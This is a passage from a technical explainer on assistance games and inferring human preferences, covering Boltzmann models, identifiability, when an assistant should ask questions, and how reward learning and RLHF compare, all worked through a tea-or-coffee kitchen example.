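where the sum runs over all her possible actions a′. Let reaching for the right tin be worth +1 and reaching for the wrong one −1. With β = 1, a tea drinker reaches for the tea with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.12. One reach therefore multiplies the odds of tea against coffee by e² = 7.4 and moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.88. A second reach, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 7.4 again.

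| β | Belief in tea after one reach | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 |

At β = 0 she reaches at random and the assistant learns nothing. As β grows, the model approaches the perfectly optimal human.

If the assistant assumes β = 1 when her true β is 0.25, it becomes overconfident. After two reaches for the tea, it assigns a probability of 0.98 to her wanting tea, when the correct probability is 0.73. Above 0.95, it expects serving tea to be worth more than asking, so it serves tea without asking. Serving tea is actually worth 0.46 on average, about half of the 0.9 that asking would have given. With the right β, it would have served tea without asking only after seeing six reaches for the tea.

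*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula from the fairly weak assumption that the human's choices fall short of the best possible reward by an average amount ε and are otherwise as random as possible. A larger ε means a smaller β. In the kitchen, a person with β = 1 falls 0.24 short of the best reward on average, and a person with β = 0.25 falls 0.76 short.

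The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. A person with β = 0.25 who values the drinks at +4 and −4 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who values them at +1 and −1. Her reaches alone can't show whether she is careless or just doesn't mind much which drink she gets.

A designer who doesn't know β can let the assistant infer it along with θ, as Dragan recommends in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*. The human model is then a mixture over values of β. If the assistant starts with β = 1 and β = 0.25 equally likely, two reaches raise its belief in tea to 0.88, instead of the 0.98 it would reach if it knew that β = 1, and it still asks. Another mixture assumes that she sometimes acts at random. If a tenth of her reaches are random, no single reach can multiply the odds by more than 0.95/0.05 = 19, however large β is for her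 other reaches.

People also have habits that reveal little about what they want. De Peuter and Kaski multiply each exponential by a prior probability for the action, which can represent such habits. If the tea tin stands in front and gets twice the weight of the coffee tin, seeing the person reach for the tea tin once raises the belief in tea to 0.81. A designer can instead learn the human model from data by recording people whose wishes are known and fitting a model that predicts their actions. This avoids the Boltzmann formula, but someone has to find out what the recorded people wanted.

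### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the stop button

Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula covers many kinds of behaviour. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, where every option stands for something the assistant might do. The human picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward of what it stands for). To interpret a new kind of behaviour, a designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for. The table does this for the kitchen, with β = 1 and a reward of 0 when nobody makes a drink.

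| What the human does | Her options | Probability if she wants tea | Probability if she wants coffee | New belief in tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: makes tea herself | make tea, make coffee, make nothing | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Comparison: prefers a video of tea-making to one of coffee-making | the two videos | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Correction: pushes the assistant's arm from the coffee tin to the tea tin | leave the arm, push it to the tea, push it to an empty shelf | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
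| Stop: switches the assistant off as it starts to make coffee | switch it off, do nothing | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Whether the human presses the stop button is weaker evidence than which tin they reach for, because the choice makes less difference to their reward. A tea drinker who presses the button gets no drink instead of the wrong one, a gain of 1, while one who reaches for the right tin instead of the wrong one gains 2.

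When a human corrects a real robot by pushing its arm, the push moves the arm at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues therefore assume that the rest of the planned path bends smoothly to follow the push, while its two ends stay fixed. The formula then uses the reward of the bent path, and the options are all the pushes the human could have given.

The list of options can change the conclusion. Suppose she pushes the arm away from the coffee tin but only as far as the empty shelf. If the list includes pushing it all the way to the tea, the belief in tea stays at 0.5, because tea drinkers and coffee drinkers are equally likely to stop halfway. If the list contains only this push and not pushing, as in Dragan's version of a correction, the belief rises to 0.73. The human sees no list, so the designer has to guess which version is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse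 Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong set of options was sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

Spoken instructions are also evidence about the parameter. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said something else. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence, since people who didn't mind walking on it would have left marks.

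If the signals are independent given θ, their likelihoods multiply. If the human reaches for the tea and also presses the stop button while coffee is being made, the belief that she wants tea rises to 0.95. But if she reaches for the tea a second time only because she missed the tin the first time, the two reaches are not independent, and the belief should stay at 0.88 rather than rise to 0.98. An assistant can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more informative later, when the assistant only had to settle details.

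### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

More data doesn't always narrow the belief down to one θ. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions an observer still can't tell apart, even with unlimited data and the correct human model. Their results hold for decision problems with finitely many states and actions, where the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

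An optimal human reveals the least about her reward function. If she takes every optimal action with nonzero probability, her policy is consistent with exactly those reward functions that make the same actions optimal in every state. In the kitchen, a person who always reaches for the tea might find the wrong drink 2 points worse or only 0.02 points worse. If asking her lowers the reward by 0.1 points, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second.

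A Boltzmann-rational human with known β reveals more, because how often she chooses an option depends on how strongly she prefers it. At β = 1, the first person reaches for the tea 88% of the time, and the second only 50.5%. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational human's policy determines her reward function except for two kinds of change.

The first is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Walking into the kitchen adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving at the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The changes cancel however long the human stays, so her behaviour can't show whether entering the kitchen has a value of its own.

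The second kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. Suppose a drinks machine delivers hot tea with probability 0.9 and cold tea with probability 0.1. If hot tea is worth 1 and cold tea −1, pressing the button is worth 0.8 on average. It is also worth 0.8 on average if hot tea is worth 0.9 and cold tea −0.1. Her use of this machine therefore can't reveal which of the two reward functions she has.

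Comparisons can be more informative than actions. If the human chooses between short pieces of behaviour with Boltzmann noise, her choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The noise makes this possible because the rate of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers one option to the other. Comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the options, so they leave more of the reward function undetermined.

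This ambiguity is often harmless when the only aim is an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that almost every source of data they consider is sufficient for that aim, with noiseless comparisons as the main exception. The same ambiguity can be serious when the environment changes. If a new machine makes hot tea only half the time, its button is worth 0 under the first set of values above and 0.4 under the second. An assistant that could get another drink worth 0.3 instead should avoid the machine in the first case and use it in the second. They show more generally that wherever the effects of actions have changed, the average reward under a function that fits the old behaviour can take any value. This result assumes that rewards vary with the next state, as they do here.

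Watching the human in varied situations helps with this problem. If the assistant sees her use both machines and can work out that one button is worth 0.8 to her and the other 0, only the values 1 and −1 fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof of a more general result. If the environments differ enough that their transition matrices are linearly independent, what the observer learns carries over to new environments even when the reward function remains partly undetermined.

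When several values of the parameter predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change their probabilities relative to each other. An assistant that hasn't settled on one of these values can therefore notice that they have different implications for the new machine, and ask the human.

### Telling what she wants from how badly she chooses

So far the observer has had a correct model of the human. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer has to infer that model too. They call the model a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same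 policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They also show that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. For someone who always reaches for the tea, three odd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

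- She has no preferences, and her planner always makes her reach for the tea.
- She gets a reward for each action she in fact takes, and she maximises her immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for each action she in fact takes, and she minimises her immediate reward.

They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function changes the length very little. "She wants tea and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "she wants coffee and reliably chooses the worst option".

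The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity. A coffee drinker with β = −1 reaches for the tea exactly as often as a tea drinker with β = 1. If the assistant initially considers both values of β equally likely, the probability it assigns to the human preferring tea stays at 0.5, even after it has seen a thousand reaches.

The results about simplicity hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code, and one can invent languages where they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate or for wine. The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. An observer can still predict behaviour, because all these explanations predict it equally well.

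Observing varied situations helped with the two machines but doesn't help here, because a coffee drinker who always picks the worst option does so in every kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which concern what people value or how rational they are and can't come from observation. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally.

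In the kitchen example, a modest assumption is enough for the assistant to infer what the human wants. If it gives β = 1 a prior probability of 0.99 and β = −1 a probability of 0.01, repeated reaches for the tea raise its probability that the human wants tea to 0.99, but no higher. The definition of an assistance game includes an assumption of this kind, that the human tries to increase the shared reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is therefore not an objection to the model, but it shows that the assistant's conclusions come partly from the definition and not only from the data.

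Subtler cases need more specific assumptions. If a woman says she wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every day, an assistant that assumes only that people mostly choose what they prefer would take her purchases as evidence that she prefers to smoke. To conclude that she wants to stop but fails, it must also assume something about addiction or about how much weight to give her words.

Another reply is to learn the human model from people whose rewards are known, and then use it for people whose rewards are not. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the model and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. The approach also has a problem in principle, because learning can reduce the number of normative assumptions but doesn't remove them. If experimenters ask people what they want, they have to assume that the answers are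 free of the biases they are trying to measure. If they set the task instead, they know the reward, but they have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

### How much harm a wrong human model does

Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behavior will ever be fully correct, except in very narrow domains. In standard models, for example, people discount the future at a constant rate and ignore risk, but psychologists have found that real people do neither. The practical question is how much a given error distorts the inferred reward.

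Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this with simulated humans with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an illusion of control. They generated 20 small random decision problems with 64 possible reward parameters and computed the exact belief after 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored each belief by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true θ. In the kitchen example, the prior has a log loss of 0.69, while a belief of 0.98 has a log loss of 0.02 if it is right and 4.0 if it is wrong.

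When the assistant had a correct model of the human, biases often helped it learn the reward. With enough data, every kind of bias except one based on prospect theory had some setting at which the assistant learned more than it did from a perfectly rational human. This can happen because a biased human's actions sometimes depend more on what she wants. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, an observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her reward was, and watching her gave the observer a log loss of 1.38. A driver who planned three steps ahead did the same unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she overtook by going off the road. She drove worse, but watching her gave the observer a log loss of 0.69.

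When the assistant wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the errors were much larger than the differences between biases, and in some cases its belief was worse than the prior. The belief can also be worse than the prior in the kitchen example. If the assistant assumes β = 1 and the true β is 0.25, its average log loss after one reach is 0.88, compared with 0.69 if it ignores the reach and 0.66 if it has the right β. A second reach raises the average loss with the wrong β to 0.91.

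Chan and colleagues found that in many cases it was enough for the assistant to model the right kind of human bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Modelling one form of short-sightedness as another still worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. They tested only simulated humans, mostly in tiny environments, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real people.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both encouraging and discouraging results for an observer who picks the single θ that makes the data most likely. The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a true human policy as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every θ, that makes the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible.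 The proof relies on a very contrived human, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

The encouraging result excludes such cases. It requires that the logarithm of each action's probability be strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures how strongly. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward weight rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. Then

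average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed policy,

where the divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. With c = 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the squared error to 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so better human models do pay off. Hong and colleagues found no large reward errors from small model errors in grid worlds or in a moon-landing game, including with data from real people. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so a designer can't take it for granted.

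Two papers from 2026 deal with errors that change during the interaction or between judgements. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring people's mistakes assume that the person's policy stays fixed, and studies how to infer the reward of a human who is still learning. For example, a guest in an unfamiliar kitchen with unlabelled tins reaches for one at random twice and gets the coffee both times. She then looks inside the tins and reaches for the tea, this time choosing with β = 1. A model that assumes β = 1 throughout assigns a probability of 0.12 to her wanting tea, whereas a model that allows for her learning assigns 0.88.

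Developers usually assume a single β when people compare a language model's answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for each comparison, lower where bias is likely to have affected the judgement. Lowering β reduces the influence of a suspect judgement, and setting it to 0 removes that influence, but neither corrects the bias. If people systematically prefer longer answers to better ones, the designer still needs a source of unbiased judgements.

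### Checking the inference

A designer can test a model of the human without knowing θ, by checking how well it predicts actions she didn't use to fit it. Suppose a new guest comes each morning, equally likely to want tea or coffee, and reaches for a tin twice. If β = 1, both reaches should be for the same tin on 79% of mornings, and if β = 0.25, on 53%. A hundred mornings would easily be enough to tell which value fits better. But good predictions can't show that the inferred θ is right, because a coffee drinker with β = −1 would reach for each tin with the same probability as a tea drinker with β = 1.

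Checking the belief itself requires another source of information about θ, such as asking the guest after she has reached. A belief is *calibrated* if the things it gives a probability of 0.9 are true nine times in ten. The assistant that wrongly assumes β = 1 gives one drink a probability of 0.98 whenever both reaches agree, but the guests' answers would show that it is right on only 73% of those mornings. The designer can summarise the comparison with the average log loss, which equals the average that the assistant expects from its own beliefs if the prior and the human model are correct. Here the assistant expects 0.37 after two reaches and gets 0.91. Simulated humans that follow the assistant's own model always pass this test, so it is informative only with real people. Their answers may also be biased, which again calls for a normative assumption.

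While helping, the assistant can also check for runs of actions to which it had assigned very low probability, the warning sign in the earlier cocoa example. In Dragan's approach, it then infers β along with the reward function. If the human seems less rational than the model assumes, the assistant's belief shifts towards low values of β, and it draws weaker conclusions from her later actions.

Suppose the assistant's model values a cocoa tin at −1 for both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to β = 1 and 0.1 to β = 0. After the human reaches for the cocoa three times, the probability of β = 0 rises to 0.77. If she then reaches for the tea, the assistant's belief that she prefers tea rises only to 0.61, compared with 0.88 if it had been certain that β = 1. Estimating β makes the assistant more cautious, but it still attributes her behaviour to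 randomness rather than to a wish for cocoa.

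## Acting while the reward is still uncertain

While the assistant is unsure of θ, it can serve the drink the human more likely wants, ask, wait for more evidence, or do work that is useful whatever the human wants. Once the human's policy is fixed, choosing among these options is a one-player problem.

### The assistance POMDP

Suppose the assistant knows the human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability of each of her actions in state s if her parameter is θ. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues show that finding the assistant's best response is then equivalent to solving a POMDP, the assistance POMDP. It has these parts:

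- The state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s, while θ stays hidden and never changes.
- The actions are the assistant's. The human's actions are now events in the environment, with probabilities that depend on θ.
- The reward for an action aᴿ is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), averaged over what a human with that θ would do.
- The observations are the human's action and the next visible state.

For a visible state s and a belief b, the best achievable value is

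V(s, b) = max over aᴿ of { average reward of aᴿ + γ × average of V(s′, b′) },

where b′ is the belief after the assistant has seen the human's response. The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second includes what the action teaches, because different actions lead to different beliefs b′.

If the assistant must serve a drink immediately and believes with probability p that the human wants tea, the expected reward of its best choice is 2p − 1 or 1 − 2p, whichever is larger. This value is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. When p starts at 0.5, a truthful answer moves it to 0 or 1 and so raises the value from 0 to 1, while asking reduces the reward by only 0.1. If the assistant's model of the human is right, more information never lowers the average value of the best choice, since the assistant could ignore it, but an answer that wouldn't change any choice adds no value.

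A best response complements the human's actions rather than imitating them. Laidlaw and colleagues stress this difference between an assistant and autocomplete tools, which only predict what the user would do next. If she is already reaching for the kettle, an autocomplete tool might correctly predict that she will fill it, but an assistant helps more by fetching a cup.

### When to ask

Since asking is worth 0.9, the assistant should ask unless its belief that the human wants tea exceeds 0.95, the threshold used earlier. With β = 1, its belief is 0.88 after it sees the human reach for the tea once. Serving is then worth 0.76, so it asks. After two reaches, its belief is 0.98 and serving is worth 0.96, so it serves.

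If a question reduces the reward by c instead of 0.1, the threshold for serving without asking is 1 − c/2. For someone who finds questions five times as annoying, the threshold is 0.75, so the assistant should serve after a single reach. If it still assumed a reduction of 0.1, it would ask her and earn 0.5 instead of 0.76. Delay also lowers the threshold. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, if asking makes the drink two steps late, then asking is worth only 0.71. The threshold falls to 0.855, and the assistant again serves after one reach.

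Looking only one question ahead can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the kitchen is noisy, and each time the assistant asks, it hears the right drink with probability 0.88, independently of earlier answers. After one answer, serving that drink has an expected reward of 0.76. A second answer either agrees, which raises the belief to 0.98, or disagrees, which returns it to 0.5. If the assistant had to serve right after the second answer, its expected reward would still be 0.76, minus 0.1 for asking, so it would do better to serve without asking. But it can ask again if the answers disagree, which raises the expected reward of asking the second question to 0.81, after subtracting 0.1 for each question from the second onward. The best policy is to keep asking until the assistant has heard one drink two more times than the other.

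These calculations are only as good as the belief they use. In the earlier example with the wrong β, the assistant's belief was 0.98 when it should have been 0.73, so it served tea and lost 0.44. The opposite error does much less harm, because an assistant whose belief is 0.73 when it should be 0.98 asks a needless question and earns 0.9 instead of 0.96. When asking reduces the reward much less than a mistake would, a designer who doubts the human model should make the assistant ask more.

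Checking the belief's calibration, as described earlier, shows whether the assistant is overconfident. If the answers to its questions nearly always name the drink it was about to serve, that suggests it is underconfident.

### When the human can't answer yet

On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah explained the 2020 paper with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and the robot can't reach her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can therefore make the crust, wait until she comes home, ask her which filling she wants and finish the pie.

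To compare this plan with others, suppose the right pie gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives 0, and all three fillings are equally likely to be right. Asking a question gives a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.9. The crust, the question and the filling take one step each, and Alice gets home after the first step.

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Make the crust, then guess the filling | 0.30 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then make the whole pie | 0.64 |
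| Make the crust, ask Alice when she is home, then fill the pie | 0.72 |

The last plan does best because the robot uses the waiting time for work that is needed under all three values of θ. An assistant can do the same in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where placing or breaking a block correctly earns +1 and doing so wrongly earns −1. A change that is right with probability p therefore has an expected immediate reward of 2p − 1, as serving tea does. Laidlaw and colleagues note that digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the house the player has in mind, while adding the final decorations requires specific information. An assistant can start digging long before it knows enough to choose the decorations.

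A helper can also learn by waiting, even when the human says nothing. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), one simulated agent knows which of two kinds of object is good, and a helper doesn't. If the first object to appear is good, the informed agent collects it, and otherwise it stays still. The helper infers from the stillness that the other kind is good, and collects every good object after that. The pair earned 9.29 per episode out of a maximum expected reward of 10, and the informed agent took only 3.98 actions. An agent trained to work alone earned 5.99 and took 29.48 actions. However, the stillness had a clear meaning because the informed agent had learned to delegate, and a person might stand still for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call.

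When the assistant has to act without getting more evidence, it may do best to *hedge*, which means choosing something acceptable under several values of θ. Suppose everyone values a cup of hot water at 0.3, and the assistant can't ask what the human wants. Hot water is then the best choice whenever the assistant's probability that the human wants tea is between 0.35 and 0.65. An assistant that knew θ would never do best by serving hot water, or by asking if it could. For example, if it knew the human wanted tea, it would earn 1 by serving tea, 0.9 by asking first, and 0.3 by serving hot water.

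The assistant may also need to protect choices it will make later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies games in which the assistant can learn nothing about θ until time t, when the human reveals it completely. Before then, the best policy trades off two quantities:

average reward before t + γᵗ × average over θ of the best value still obtainable at t.

For example, suppose the assistant can earn 0.1 now by throwing away the coffee tin to clear some space. If the human turns out to want coffee, she gets no drink, which is worth 0. If she comes down one step later and γ is 0.9, throwing the tin away is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and keeping it is worth 0.9. If she won't come down for 16 steps, throwing it away is worth 0.193 and keeping it is worth 0.185, so the assistant throws it away. Whether the assistant preserves her options therefore depends on how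 soon she will use them. A designer who wants an assistant never to destroy certain things can't rely on its uncertainty about θ alone.

### Assistance compared with learning the reward first

A more familiar plan is to learn the reward and then pursue it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, which looks back at the period of the assistive bandit paper, describes a naive version of this plan. Developers would use IRL to recover a reward function for human values from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. People saw many problems with the plan at the time, and the CIRL paper tried to address some of them.

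Shah and colleagues define both approaches formally to compare the best possible system of each kind. A reward learner has two separate modules. One interacts with the human to estimate the reward function, and the other acts to maximise the estimated reward. An assistant does both jobs in one module, and learns about θ only because it predicts that this will help it get more reward later.

Reward learning is formally a special case of assistance, which Shah and colleagues call two-phase communicative assistance. In the first phase, the human and the assistant can only communicate. In the second, the assistant acts on the world and learns nothing more from the human. The best policy is to form a belief about θ in the first phase and then maximise average reward under that belief, as a reward learner does.

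A reward learner can't follow the best plan for the pie because it has to finish learning before it starts the crust. It must either guess the filling or do nothing until it can ask Alice. An assistant can plan to ask a question partway through its work and choose later steps based on the answer, so it can make the crust while it waits for Alice.

A robot that plans its actions together with its questions can also tell which questions are worth asking. In TalkRL, Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Every answer narrows down θ, so all three questions are useful to a module that only learns θ. A robot that also plans its actions can predict that the Martians probably won't come, and leave that question until they are on their way. In the POMDP, no answer about the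 Martians would change what the robot does this week, so asking now has a downside but no benefit.

An assistant can learn from ordinary behaviour as well as from answers, and use what it learns straight away. Shah describes a robot that is loading the dishwasher when it notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot then fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch someone bake from start to finish and help the next time, but it couldn't help while they were still baking.

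People often suggest to Shah that the two modules take turns, with perhaps ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. He and his colleagues analysed this approach, which they call interactive reward learning, and concluded that it doesn't solve the problem. In the pie example, an acting module with ten steps makes the crust and then guesses at the filling, because its plan doesn't account for the learning module's next turn, when it could ask Alice. A turn that ended right after the crust would give the right result, but only by luck.

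Passing on a whole belief instead of a single reward function, which Shah says a reward learner may do, also helps less than one might expect. When no more evidence can arrive, maximising average reward under a belief b is the same as maximising the single reward function

R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ),

where the sum runs over all values of θ. Suppose the belief in tea is 0.6 and hot water is available. A system that treats the most likely θ as correct serves tea and earns 0.2 on average. A system that maximises R̄ serves hot water and earns 0.3. An assistant that can still ask earns 0.9. One could also make the second module cautious, for instance by maximising the reward in the worst case. In the kitchen, it would then serve hot water unless it had ruled out tea or coffee entirely.

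The 2020 paper is about optimal systems, and Shah acknowledges that it doesn't say how to build one. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the human might have and update these probabilities as it watches her. Just 40 independent yes-or-no preferences produce about a trillion combinations, and the assistant also has to plan for the ways she might reveal each one. Solving a POMDP exactly is intractable for the same reason. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offers efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, but they guarantee only a fraction of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn. Shah left the search for practical algorithms to others, but still thinks AI systems should reason as the assistance model suggests.

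### Why people still learn the reward first

For many tasks the restriction doesn't lower the reward earned. In the drinks example, a reward learner that asks its question in the opening phase earns 0.9, the same as an assistant that starts with a belief of 0.5. The reward learner earns less when the human isn't available at the start, when useful evidence arrives during the work, or when there are far more possible questions than anyone would want to answer.

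Separate modules are also simpler to build. Developers can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm once they have a reward function, and they can improve either module without changing the other. They can also inspect the reward function before anything acts on it, for example by checking that it ranks spilled tea below no tea. A similar check is harder on a neural network trained to assist, because it may have no separate representation of its belief about θ.

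Another large practical difference is the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that solving an assistance game, unlike RLHF, requires a model that predicts how people will respond to the AI's actions. A reward learner that uses comparisons must assume something about how people judge, but it doesn't have to predict what they will do next. For example, an assistant that expects Alice to come home and answer its question can be left with an empty crust if she goes to the cinema instead.

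People can also give this kind of feedback without special training. Bıyık, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that general-purpose robot models currently need so many expert demonstrations for each specialised task that the cost is a barrier to using them. Bıyık's methods let non-experts adapt a robot with comparisons, rankings, ratings or plain language, and use active learning to get more information from each piece of feedback.

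### What RLHF loses

When developers train a language model with RLHF, they fit one reward function for scoring replies to many people's judgements. This function doesn't record what a particular user wants, but the model can still learn about her from the conversation. RLHF therefore doesn't commit the model to choosing tea for every user, or coffee for every user. Whether the trained model asks her which she wants depends on how the reward function scores replies that ask.

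Laidlaw and colleagues wrote in 2025 that RLHF discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers because it trains models to produce single replies that people rate highly. Suppose 60% of people who ask for "a drink" want tea, and raters judge each reply alone, giving 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Serving tea scores 0.2 on average. A question scores −0.1, because the rater sees the inconvenience but not the drink that would have followed, so training favours serving tea. If raters judged the whole conversation, asking and then serving the right drink would score 0.9, and the same training method would favour asking.

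So judging single replies causes more of the problem here than using a single reward function. But judging whole conversations requires someone to answer the model's questions during training. If developers use a simulated user for this, they need a model of how people respond, which RLHF had avoided needing.

Shah makes a related distinction on TalkRL between how developers train a system and how it behaves after training. Learning from human feedback can produce a system that acts like an assistant, asking questions and revising its plans, or one that acts like a reward learner. Chan found a similar result with a different training method. The trained assistants learned to query the human even though they never observed the reward.

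Using a single reward function causes a loss when the judgements leave the reward uncertain. In the earlier example of the drinks machines, two reward functions fitted the human's behaviour equally well. The new machine was worth 0 under the first and 0.4 under the second, while another drink was worth 0.3 under both. If the two functions are equally likely, a system that adopts the second uses the new machine and gets an average reward of 0.2. A system that averages the two functions chooses the other drink and gets 0.3. Finding out which function is right would raise this to 0.35, so a question is worth asking if asking it reduces the reward by less than 0.05. A system that has adopted either function as correct assigns no value to that question. Its developers can still collect more judgements and fit the function again, but they have to notice the uncertainty themselves.

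## How the human can act so as to teach

An assistance POMDP gives the human no reason to teach, but people who know that someone is learning from them often act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a watching robot to get coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps spare supplies. Once the human is a player in the game, she has a reason to do this, because an assistant that knows more about θ can earn more reward for both of them.

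### Paperclips and staples

In *apprenticeship*, a human demonstrates a task and the assistant later does it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an assistance game with a learning phase, in which the two take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which only the assistant acts. The human's actions in the learning phase both earn reward and inform the assistant, so teaching may mean giving up some immediate reward.

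In their example, each phase is a single action. The human needs office supplies, and θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

The assistant gets no more evidence after that, so it should maximise average reward under its belief. Because the reward is linear in θ, only the mean of the belief matters. If the mean is m, 90 paperclips are worth 90m on average, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. The assistant should therefore make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

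Suppose the human acts as an expert working alone, who makes the items worth most to her and ignores the assistant. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. If the assistant expects this and sees two staples, its belief about θ is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips, and 50 of each item if it sees one of each. The assistant is doing ordinary IRL, which is the best response to an expert.

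But a human who knows that the assistant will respond like this is really choosing between three totals.

| She makes | The assistant makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert would make two staples. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but raises the total by about 4. One of each beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92 (about 0.446), and it beats two paperclips when θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between these values.

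This example proves the theorem that, in some apprenticeship games, expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects it. The theorem doesn't quantify the gain from teaching, which is small here because the two policies differ for only 11% of the values of θ. Teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, from 69.0 to 69.3.

### Instructive demonstrations

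The gain was much larger when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task. For the first half of the game, a human steers a robot around a grid, starting in the middle. The robot then starts again from a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square is a sum of features weighted by θ. Each feature is strongest at one point on the map and fades with distance.

An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is and little else. Computing the most instructive path exactly is hard, so the simulated human uses an approximation. She works out the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her θ. She then picks the path that maximises

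(reward of the path) − η × (squared distance between the path's feature totals and φ_θ),

where η sets how much she cares about teaching.

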